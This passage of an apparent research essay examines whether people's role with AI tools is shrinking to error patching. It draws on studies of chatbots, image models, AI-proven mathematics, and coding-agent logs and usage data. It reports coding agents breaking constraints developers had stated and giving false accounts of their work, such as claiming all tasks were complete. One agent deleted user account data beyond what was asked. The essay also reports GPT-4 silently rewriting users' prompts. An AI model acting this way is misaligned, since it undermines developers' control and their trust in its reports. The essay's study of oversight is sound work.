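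It is harder to say how often people knowingly adopted the assistant's goals, because CoTrace counts a requirement once somebody has stated it or both sides treat it as binding, whether or not the user thought about it. Simulated conversations, in which one language model played the user and another the assistant, suggest why users might not think about a requirement. Assistants fully carried out 35% of their own requirements in the same turn they introduced them. A real user would first see such a requirement in finished work, and would then have to notice it and object.

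When the simulated users could leave their requests underspecified, the share of requirements set by the assistant rose from 31% to 70%. In one case, the simulated user suggested that two navigation problems might be relevant to a literature review. The assistant then set several binding conditions, including that the section had to be one continuous narrative without subheadings. The number of requirements in a session had essentially no correlation with the quality of the result.

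One finding seems to point the other way. In logs of people working with agents, which can act without sending a message first, the agents introduced only 5% of the requirements in academic writing, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents show less initiative in shaping goals. That reading is doubtful, because CoTrace detects only stated goals. If an agent picks a structure for a report without mentioning it, CoTrace misses that decision about the goal. In the simulations, making assistants send a message before each tool use raised the share of requirements they introduced from 24.5% to 42.9%. The messages may have prompted new proposals, as Kim and colleagues think, or they may have revealed decisions that the assistants would otherwise have made silently.

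The paper's title paraphrases one of ten participants who planned trips with a chatbot and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. This participant agreed with the final output but hadn't "necessarily" made the "micro decisions" behind it. Nine of the ten noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed. On average, they lowered their rating of their share of the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings of how much they had shaped the goals moved by one point on average, some up and some down, and ended slightly higher overall. In this small group, people misjudged who had set the goals but didn't consistently claim the AI's goals as their own. Seeing CoTrace's numbers may also have swayed their ratings.

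### Better image models and longer prompts

Kim and colleagues' logs cover a mixture of models, so we can't tell from them whether people hand over more of the goal as models improve. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) varied the model in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they asked people online to reproduce a target image by describing it to an image generator, with at least ten attempts each. The 1,893 people in the final sample used DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts, and they didn't know which they had.

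People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of both sets of prompts, so the extra words were not padding. People with the better model were also more likely to build on their previous prompt rather than start again.

DALL-E 3 users' images came closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users' images, by 0.0164 on a measure of image similarity, or about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out how much of this was due to the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The change of model alone gave an improvement of 0.0084, about half of the total. The other half came from the way people had changed their prompts. The DALL-E 3 users' longer prompts gave no reliable benefit on DALL-E 2, so people had adapted to what the better model could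 do.

This is evidence against the idea that people automatically say less when a system can do more. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, spent less time on each applicant when their AI was better. A better system may well reduce the effort people put into checking answers, as the recruiters did, and increase the effort they put into giving instructions, as the image makers did. But the image-making experiment provides little evidence about how people set goals, because everyone was given the target image as their goal. Participants also had to make ten attempts, so they couldn't stop after a good first image.

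Prompts may not keep growing as systems improve. Jahani and colleagues model the quality of the output as Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the system's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into prompts. If each unit of effort reduces the user's net benefit by k, the best amount of effort is x* = ln(θs/k)/(θs). They write that this amount rises with capability, but it does so only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. With s = 1 and k = 0.1, the best effort climbs from 3.5 at θ = 0.2 to a peak of 3.7 at θ = 0.27, then falls to 2.3 at θ = 1. By this formula, people should write more as a weak system improves, then less as it improves further. An experiment that compared only two early models could easily have missed the later fall.

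GPT-4's secret rewriting of users' prompts cut the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which might have made the picture more attractive but did not help users copy the target. This is a small, measurable case of a system replacing a person's goal with a similar one. Users could see that the image was wrong but could not know that GPT-4 had altered their instructions, so they could only keep adjusting prompts that it would rewrite again.

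### Mathematics when software finds the errors

Mathematics is a different kind of test because software can now do most of the error finding. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from earlier ones, so nobody needs to search the steps of an accepted proof for mistakes. If human oversight of mathematics consisted only of error patching, people would have almost nothing left to do.

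On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports that he compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms behind the results, and ran the proof through Lean's core checker and a second, independently written one. None of these checks found an error. Claude Code ran them for him, so even the mechanical part of checking needed little human labour.

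Rubinstein also explains why the five theorems, as written in Lean, correctly express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. Lean can't check this, because it would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement. Somebody who knows what the hypothesis means has to compare it with the Lean version, but that person has to study only the five statements and the definitions they use, not 17 million lines. Monperrus hoped for the same reduction in work when he proposed that people review a specification instead of the code.

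Results from an earlier Google DeepMind mathematics agent show why the comparison matters. According to The Decoder, 63 of the agent's 200 clearly gradable answers were mathematically correct, but only 13 answered the question posed. In the other 50, the agent had interpreted the question in a way that made it trivial. A proof checker would have accepted those 50 answers, and only someone who understood the question would have noticed that they were useless.

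It's less clear what people contributed to finding the Riemann proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered it "working with Claude", which doesn't settle who had which ideas. The division of labour is more fully documented for a result that DeepMind posted on 2 December 2026.

That result concerns class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in number systems larger than the integers. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of these groups. They predicted an average of exactly 2 for the part associated with the prime 5 in a family of systems called imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they hadn't even shown that the average was finite.

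DeepMind's Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved it with one human collaborator, Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and visiting researcher at DeepMind. The Chinese report *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (新智元, 2026) describes how the agents divided the work. Several tried different routes in parallel, while others reviewed the drafts, assuming every step was false until proved. The system recorded dead ends and the partial results that survived review. The agents first came close to proving that the average was finite, then succeeded. The research team pressed for the exact value, and the agents eventually reached 2.

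Pagano only then understood enough of the argument to extract its central idea. He turned the idea into a general method for any odd prime and gave the method back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove the main result of a second paper. A related system, Aletheia2, used it to improve the known bound for the prime 7. Hardly any of Pagano's reported contribution was error patching. In Sheridan's terms, he learned from one task and used the lesson to plan the next.

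The order of events matters too, since the person who planned the later work had first studied what the machines had done. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) relays the lab's description of the discovery as the system's work under Pagano's guidance. For the first proof, that guidance may have been little more than choosing the problem and refusing to settle for a weaker answer. Aletheia2 also helped Pagano work out the general method. As far as the accounts show, the agents never tried to continue without him, so it's unclear how much of the later progress depended on his insight.

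Other results involved even less human input. In November 2026 Google published six papers by Cogentic, one of them containing a faster proven method of factoring whole numbers. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that no person was involved beyond the initial prompt. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) had already grouped its mathematical results by how much people took part, and it listed a paper on arithmetic geometry as having no human intervention. The only human input to such proofs is goal setting, which is the opposite of what the composition claim predicts, and that input may be a single sentence. However, these are successes that a company chose to publish, and nobody would have announced the prompts that failed.

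People have also made repairs, some of which took a great deal of skill. AI Beat (2026) described how the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby used a DeepMind system on a long-standing problem about finite groups. One agent produced a proof and another found a gap in it. Lackenby saw how to fill the gap, and the system finished the argument. By the definition used here this was error patching, since he repaired a defect without changing the goal, but his contribution, though a small share of the input, was essential because the system couldn't do that step itself.

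Two papers from the autumn of 2026 on related problems about elliptic curves give unusually exact accounts of who did what. *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over quintic fields* (September 2026) credits Claude with two of the lemmas and their proofs, and with help in exploring ideas and writing code. For *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all of the mathematics in the first version, and Claude checked it and drafted the manuscript. The author then went through the paper line by line, rewrote most of it, and took responsibility for the content.

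The sextic author was nominally an editor, like the people who received a finished poem. But the poetry editors left too much of the poem unchanged, while this author rewrote most of the draft and reports understanding it completely, which is far more than finding errors would require. Much of the human effort around AI proofs is also aimed at understanding them. Rubinstein, again with AI help, is writing a readable guide to the Riemann proof. The guide's second version ran to 265 pages and still didn't prove the central inequality, but reduced it to thirteen hypotheses, none of them proved outright. Within five days of Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines. A November headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, described mathematicians as racing to simplify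 AI proofs.

People also still judge which results are worth having. The physicist Matthew Schwartz let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, and it found links between his calculations and a dozen other fields, including ecology and population genetics. Schwartz recounts in *Claude-shaped science* (2026) that the links were often correct but unremarkable at first, and that he worked with specialists to steer the project toward questions their fields cared about. Anthropic published the account, and it concerns science more broadly than mathematics. Still, it describes a kind of failure that no proof checker could catch, because the results were correct but few people wanted them.

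People may be able to direct AI in this way only as fast as they can understand what it produces. The sextic paper's author already has AI-generated proofs for the next four cases of the problem, and plans to work through the arguments before combining three of the proofs with the sextic result in one paper of about 120 pages.

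## Public session logs: what users of coding agents correct

The accounts of AI-assisted proofs come from a few mathematicians who chose to describe how they worked. Programmers leave a much larger record, because coding agents save a transcript of each session and some developers publish theirs alongside their code. Researchers can search these transcripts for every message where a user objected to something the agent did.

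### How SWE-chat records pushback

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains nearly 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The 589 developers had installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish its records. Entire records what the user and the agent write and each action the agent takes. When a developer commits a change (saves it to the project's permanent history), Entire also records which lines came from the agent and which from the person. As of September 2026, the collection held about 229,000 user prompts. Roughly 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own repository.

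A language model then read each prompt and the conversation before it, and classified the prompt as pushback if the user was correcting or rejecting what the agent had just done, or reporting a failure in it. In one correction, the user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. In one rejection, the user reverted the agent's work and asked for a completely different approach. In one failure report, after the agent announced a successful fix, the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still not working.

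Users pushed back in about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. In Claude Code sessions, pushback and interruptions together came to 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported for its own users.

The 46% includes cases where the user changed the goal and the agent may have done nothing wrong, so it isn't an error rate. The instructions to the labelling model count a change of requirements, direction or scope as a correction, and their examples include "on second thought, skip the tests". The dataset card for the first release, SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat*, listed changed requirements as a separate class, but the current labels combine them with ordinary corrections.

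Some interruptions are also decisions about the plan. The action Claude Code takes when it has finished planning and is ready to start work makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Users evidently often step in just after the agent has proposed a plan and before it has changed any code, when it is easiest to change what it will do.

The labels are fairly rough. Two people independently labelled 90 prompts as pushback or not, and agreed on 85. The model matched people's agreed labels on 79 out of 100 prompts, and on only 67 when it also had to choose the type of pushback. If most of its mistakes were in one direction, the true share could be well above or below 46%.

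### A steady rate while agents write more of the code

Baumann and colleagues plot the rates of pushback, interruption and clarification in SWE-chat from January to September 2026 and describe all three as relatively stable. If human input were turning into error patching, pushback should have taken up a growing share of prompts over that period.

During those months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the paper calls vibe coding, rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. Objections made up about the same share of users' input in these sessions as in the ones where users wrote some or all of the code themselves.

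The sample changed as the number of repositories grew from 205 in the April release to 707 in September and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. If the early users came to push back more, newcomers who pushed back less could have kept the overall rate flat.

*Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, Du and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by tracking each developer over successive sessions. It used a language model to score 2,774 SWE-chat sessions, all from developers who had contributed at least two, on traits such as how far the developer handed over control of the workflow or supplied evidence about failures. The average scores stayed level or declined slightly from one session to the next. This is only weak evidence that individuals aren't changing, because none of the traits measures correction itself and the sessions cover a short period.

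Baumann and colleagues also used a model to classify the user in each session by type. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and makes precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. Even in vibe coding sessions, 36.7% of users were of this type. Users who changed the overall goal partway through made up 4.6% of users in vibe coding sessions and 8.0% in other sessions.

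The nitpicker seems close to an error patcher. But a nitpicker starts with a goal and keeps it, and the label doesn't show whether the nitpicks concern faults or preferences. It is also hard to separate corrections of detail from changes of goal. In the paper's example of someone who changed their mind, the user first asked the agent to hide a command and then to remove it altogether, which another reader might call a correction of detail. The model's choice of type matched people's in 69 of 100 sessions, and its instructions were to prefer "nitpicker" to "other" when a user made specific technical demands.

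### What goes wrong between developers and agents

Pushback labels don't show what the user was objecting to. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They took 5,785 sessions from the first SWE-chat release and the rest from chat histories that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory, and published. About 60% of all the sessions were editor sessions, in which the assistant works inside the developer's code editor. In the others, developers ran an agent from the command line, which usually means handing over larger tasks.

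The researchers defined misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each session as a whole and had it record every breakdown it found, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 records, many of them unsound. Some described agent behaviour that the developer hadn't minded, and others listed a task as skipped when the agent's actions were merely missing from the log. A second pass by the same model removed nearly half and left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

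GPT-5.4 then labelled the form, cause, damage and resolution of each episode. It matched the experts' labels for form in 84 of 100 cases and for cause in 72. An episode could have more than one form, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Form of breakdown | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
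| Agent gave a false account of its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Agent misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Agent did more than the developer had asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Agent ran a malformed command or used a tool wrongly | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Broken constraints and misread intentions were each more common than faulty code. In command-line sessions, broken constraints were nearly six times as common as faulty code. The constraints were often modest, such as a request to reuse an existing to-do list or to mark a task as done only after the developer approved it.

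These episodes were far less common than the pushback figures suggest. Tang and colleagues found about 13 per 100 user messages in editor sessions and 5 per 100 in command-line sessions, but they cite a pushback rate of 41% for the first SWE-chat release, which supplied most of their command-line sessions. One breakdown can lead to several objections, and the second pass removed many doubtful cases, but much of the gap probably comes from pushback that was ordinary steering. The difference between 41% in the first release and 46% in the current one isn't evidence that pushback rose, because the labels changed between releases.

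In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The log showed a resolution in 9% of cases, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on continuous human review. But the 91% figure is partly circular, because a breakdown entered the data only if a developer had objected to it. The data therefore mostly exclude mistakes that agents caught and fixed on their own.

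An agent's false reports about its work are a particular problem for someone who only patches errors, because they affect where that person looks. One developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that it worked, and the agent replied that all ten items were complete. In the next message, the developer reported that adding an extra IP address failed because the database had no column for it. A developer who trusted the agent's report would have had no reason to try that feature.

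### Fewer breakdowns, and a different mix

Tang and colleagues also tracked the episodes from February 2025 to April 2026. Their frequency fell at a rate of about ten per 100 user messages a year. Broken constraints and false accounts made up a growing share of the episodes, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell.

Much of the overall fall may come from a change in the kind of session. Command-line sessions made up more of the data in later months, and they had about eight fewer episodes per 100 messages than editor sessions to begin with. Tang and colleagues checked the shares separately for each kind of session but report the fall in the overall rate only for both combined.

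The share of broken constraints rose significantly in both kinds of session. That rise is better supported than the rise in the share of false accounts, which wasn't significant within either kind alone. The share of misread intentions showed no significant trend in either kind.

Constraint violations can make up a growing share of breakdowns even as they become rarer. For example, if breakdowns fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages while the share involving constraint violations rose from 30% to 45%, violations would fall from 6 to 4.5 per 100 messages. The safest reading is that agents improved faster at writing correct code than at following instructions. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible, because it can use tests to reward working code automatically, while it is harder to measure whether an agent respected a developer's wishes. Developers may also have started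 stating more constraints, giving agents more to break.

### Repairing a defect or restating a goal

The published episodes include clear cases of corrections that repair a defect and of corrections that state what the person wants. Whether these corrections support the composition claim depends on how many there are of each kind.

In one, a developer asked for more test cases to make a set of tests more thorough. The agent added a test that expected a function for standardising years to return 1961. The function returned 1936, the test failed, and the developer pasted in the error message. This was a defect repair, because the developer still wanted what they had asked for, and anyone who ran the tests could have reported the problem without knowing the developer's plans. Someone still had to decide whether the test or the function was wrong, and Tang and colleagues assume that it was the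 test.

In another episode, a developer asked an agent why the second slide of a presentation was "showing landscape". The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides to a 4:3 format, which it described as portrait. The developer replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape". This reply rejected the agent's change and stated for the first time in the exchange what the slides should look like. No test could have caught the mistake, because a 4:3 presentation works and only the developer knew that the format was wrong.

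In other corrections, the user insists on a limit to what the agent may do. One developer wanted people to be able to log in to a service without a password. The agent changed the setup, which replaced the store of user accounts and lost existing user data. The developer objected furiously, then found that the agent's next change would have deleted the accounts again. The developer recovered what they could by hand and told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a safe recovery. The correction was accurate and forceful, but it came too late to save the data. A rule against touching the accounts, set and enforced beforehand, might have saved it.

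Defects in the work itself account for a minority of what these users corrected. Episodes can have several labels, so adding the shares in the table gives bounds rather than exact totals. At most 32% of the episodes involved faulty code, a wrong diagnosis or a malformed command, which is the total if no episode involved more than one of these. At least 45% involved a misread intention, a broken constraint or overreach, since the remaining labels cover at most 55%.

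The other corrections don't necessarily set new goals. Tang and colleagues traced about 15% of all episodes, and 44% of those where the agent misread the user's intention, to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. In these cases, the person is most likely to be stating a goal late. When an agent breaks a constraint, the person has already said what they want and only has to repeat it. One SWE-chat user asked an agent to update a README file, a project's introductory document, but the agent started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and sent the original request again, word for word.

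A message like that adds nothing to the goal, so by itself it is closer to repair than to direction. But an agent can only break a constraint that someone has set, so the 38% of episodes with broken constraints are evidence that people had set limits earlier in the session and were still enforcing them. These episodes also show people spending effort on repeating instructions that they should have had to give only once.

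In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers likewise said that they intervene mainly when an agent departs from the intent, scope or direction of the task. 65% said an agent should pause and check with them about changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should do so when instructions are ambiguous. Claude Code's 3% rate of clarifying questions suggests that users often learn how the agent resolved an ambiguity only from the finished work.

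Asking more questions at the start wouldn't catch every goal, because users form some goals only during the session. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built simulated users from recorded sessions to replay the same work with a different agent. They had language models list each thing the real user wanted and the conditions that led the user to ask for it. A request might depend on finishing another task, on something the user learned from the agent, or on an event such as a failing test. In 23 of the 58 tasks they replayed with five newer models, at least one request arose only because of a particular event in the session.

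Even the most careful user couldn't have put such a request in the opening instructions. The researchers chose sessions in which the user objected to at least one of the agent's actions, so these requests may be less common in sessions that go smoothly. If the agent avoids the event that prompts a request, for instance by writing code that passes the test, the user may never make the request.

### Goals that arrive message by message

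*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group as the misalignment research, shows how ordinary this is. It analysed 74,998 messages from 11,579 editor sessions with the assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A language model sorted the messages into 20 types, and a message could belong to more than one. The sessions, like most of those in the later study, came from published SpecStory histories, so the two studies must overlap heavily and aren't independent evidence.

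Users asked for something new in only 5.9% of messages. They asked for changes to existing code in about 25%, reported a failure in 24%, and redirected the assistant in 7.2% because its code ran but wasn't what they had meant. In another 7.8% they asked for advice or planned the next steps, and in 6.1% they set limits on what the assistant could do or told it how to behave.

The researchers call this pattern progressive specification. Users start with an incomplete request and add to it after seeing the result. Some later messages respond to a misunderstanding, but others reflect a change of plan or a change elsewhere in the project. For example, one user asked the assistant to update a web page because they had just added a field to the database behind it.

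According to *Programming by Chat*, users' descriptions of symptoms often introduce requirements. One user complained that a "table doesn't update until I refresh", which may have been the first time they said that the table should update by itself. The 24% of messages that reported failures is therefore too high an estimate of pure repair, though the study doesn't calculate by how much.

Human input shifted toward correction within a session. Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones, and 16% of them asked for something new, compared with 4% of later messages. Messages that redirected the assistant rose from 0.7% of openings to 8.4% of later messages, and failure reports became more common as a session went on. But each new session began with another request. The study doesn't compare one period with another, so it can't show whether human input also shifts toward correction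 over successive generations of models.

The researchers also grouped the 4,864 sessions that had at least four messages. The groups overlapped heavily, so they are only rough descriptions. In one group, which held a fifth of the sessions, failure reports rose from 44% of messages at the start to 60% at the end. This group came closest to error patching, although even these sessions typically began with a request to change something. Another 9% of sessions consisted largely of messages such as "continue", which are closer to approval than to repair. In a further 16%, half of the messages were questions, mostly about plans or how the project worked.

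Users tended to report what they saw going wrong and leave the assistant to find the cause. In 4% of messages, they asked it to check code or test results. *Programming by Chat* warns that if users rely on an assistant to write the code, explain it and judge whether it works, nobody independent is left to catch its mistakes.

### What never reaches the log

All three studies count only typed objections, so they miss developers who rewrite a bad line or throw away the whole attempt without comment. SWE-chat gives some idea of the scale, because it compares what agents wrote with what developers committed. People deleted about 30% of the lines that agents wrote. In 92 of the 100 deletions that Baumann and colleagues examined, the code didn't reappear in any form.

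Silent repairs probably exaggerate the gap between broken constraints and faulty code. Tang and colleagues point out that a developer can fix a small coding mistake in the editor without comment, but has to say something to an agent that keeps ignoring an instruction. However, the gap is much wider in command-line sessions than in editor sessions, and one might expect the opposite if silent repairs explained all of it, since repairs by hand are easiest in an editor.

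Counts of user pushback also miss errors that nobody noticed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) distinguishes visible failures, which the user reacts to, from invisible ones, where the output is wrong but the user seems satisfied and may even thank the AI. A count of pushback classifies invisible failures as successes, so the logs can't test the detection claim directly.

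More flaws seem to get past users when agents write nearly all the code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 suspected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Yet users pushed back about as often in vibe coding sessions as in the others, so similar rates of pushback don't guarantee equally safe code. The scanner flags risky patterns without confirming that they can be exploited, and a third of its findings came from a single rule. The projects may also have differed in ways that affect security.

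The developers in these studies had chosen to publish their work. *AgentLogs* (2026), which collects public records of GitHub's cloud agents without asking developers to install anything, argues that SWE-chat's method favours successful sessions, because a session enters the data only if the developer commits its record. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could affect the average success score, which was 73 out of 100 for the recorded sessions, as rated by a model. If a fifth of all sessions were missing because developers had abandoned them, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be about 59. The missing sessions might contain the most objections, or very few if people gave up instead of arguing.

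The type of project may matter even more for the composition claim. Two-thirds of the repositories in *Programming by Chat* had a single contributor, and most were personal or at an early stage. Someone building their own software has to decide what it should do. An employee working from a manager's specification might send an agent far fewer messages about goals and a larger proportion about defects.

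## Company usage data: who decides, who approves and who interrupts

Companies that make coding agents can study people who never publish their sessions, such as employees working on private code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a language model read the transcripts and the researchers worked from its labels. Outsiders can't recheck these labels, although they can recheck those in SWE-chat. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, where Claude Code runs without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic says makes up a substantial share of activity.

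### Who makes the decisions

The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and then attributed it to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover how to do it, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

In the earlier dashboard example, the request for a delete feature would count as planning by the developer, and the choice of files to edit would count as execution by Claude. Making deletion permanent would count as planning by Claude, provided the model detected it.

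On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Kim and colleagues found a similar division in chatbot conversations, where people did most of the goal shaping and the models did nearly all of the execution. So people who use coding agents interactively still seem to set most of the goals. But the composition claim is about change over time, and the 70% is a single average for the seven months, so it doesn't show whether the users' share changed.

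The average also doesn't show how users split their own decisions between planning and execution. Suppose a user makes 70% of 10 planning decisions and 20% of 35 execution decisions, which is seven of each. If the session had more execution decisions, then at the same percentages most of the user's decisions would be about execution.

The 70% also depends heavily on whose decision it counts as when Claude proposes an approach and the user replies "yes". If it counts as the user's, the 70% includes some plans that users approved without reading. If it counts as Claude's, the 70% leaves out plans that users considered carefully. Anthropic checked its labels against automatic records and against another strong model, which agreed on the majority of sessions. It didn't treat human labels as the standard, because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

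Users who left the planning to Claude also checked in less often. Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, but only about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Users with the least say over the plan therefore had fewer chances to correct the work along the way, which is closer to full delegation than to error patching.

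Knowing the subject seems to help people rescue a session that goes wrong. The model rated each user's expertise at the task, and Anthropic compared users doing similar work. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. A verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. However, the model judged expertise partly by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom, so the result may show little more than that well-steered sessions end better.

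### Fewer sessions spent fixing code

The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. This doesn't necessarily mean that people spent less time patching the agent's errors, because the category covers all broken code, including bugs that a colleague wrote years ago. Each session also received only one label, for its main purpose, so a session in which someone requests a new feature and then corrects the agent twenty times counts as building.

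Part of the fall in fixing comes from growth in other kinds of work. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of sessions. Writing documents and analysing data together rose from about 10% to 20%. Among the remaining sessions, fixing fell from about 43% to about 32%, a drop of a quarter instead of two-fifths. Better agents may account for some of that drop, either by writing code that breaks less often or by fixing in one session what used to take several.

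### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

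More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action but keep watching. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets Claude run has to step in when it goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account, describing experienced users as granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

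Longer turns could also produce more interruptions without closer supervision. If a new user's turn contained 10 actions and an experienced user's contained 20, they would interrupt about 0.5% and 0.45% of actions. Experience may not be the cause either, because only people who like the tool reach 750 sessions. Everyone in this analysis signed up after 19 September 2025, so a person with 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such people may have been willing to let agents run from the start.

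Watching also becomes harder when several agents are working at once. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its heaviest users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. In the flight-simulator experiments, people monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do and badly when they had other tasks.

A model also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user had enough help already or wanted to take the next step personally. Users changed the requirements in only 5%.

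These figures don't measure how much of the interrupting was error patching, because the 32% combines repairs with new information from the user. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. These are mostly disagreements about direction and scope. The 5% for changed requirements is also a poor measure of how often people revise their goals, because someone who changes their mind can usually wait for the turn to end.

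The average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. This suggests that staff intervened less because they had less to correct, not just because they had stopped looking. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, so it could have overlooked the same errors as the staff. The average also counts corrections and new instructions together.

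### Commands approved, plans rejected

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users seem to exercise their veto while the goal is still open, which suggests that they still direct their agents, since one would otherwise expect them to approve plans as readily as commands. A rejection is also clearer evidence of a decision than an approval is.

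This gap could arise even if people examined plans and commands equally closely, because a prompt usually covers one command while a plan contains many choices. If users object to 3% of choices in both cases, the chance that a plan with 16 independent choices contains at least one they object to is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Still, people probably do examine commands less closely, given how many dangerous ones the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved.

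Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, and some rejections may only be requests for an addition. People who ask for a plan may care more about planning than those who don't. The rejections also don't show whether users were changing the goal or fixing a faulty approach to it.

Formal plans are also fairly rare. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues counted 2,966 cases of Claude Code finishing a plan and asking to start work. Even if each came from a different session, they would cover only about a quarter of the Claude Code sessions in the collection. The 39% therefore applies to a minority of sessions, and in the rest users had no formal plan to reject.

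The approval rate for commands has risen over time. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93%, so if the company counted the same way both times, refusals have fallen from 7% to 3%. Newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, or users may have paid less attention, and we can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw, and many users have set up ways to skip them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, according to Anthropic. It says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions.

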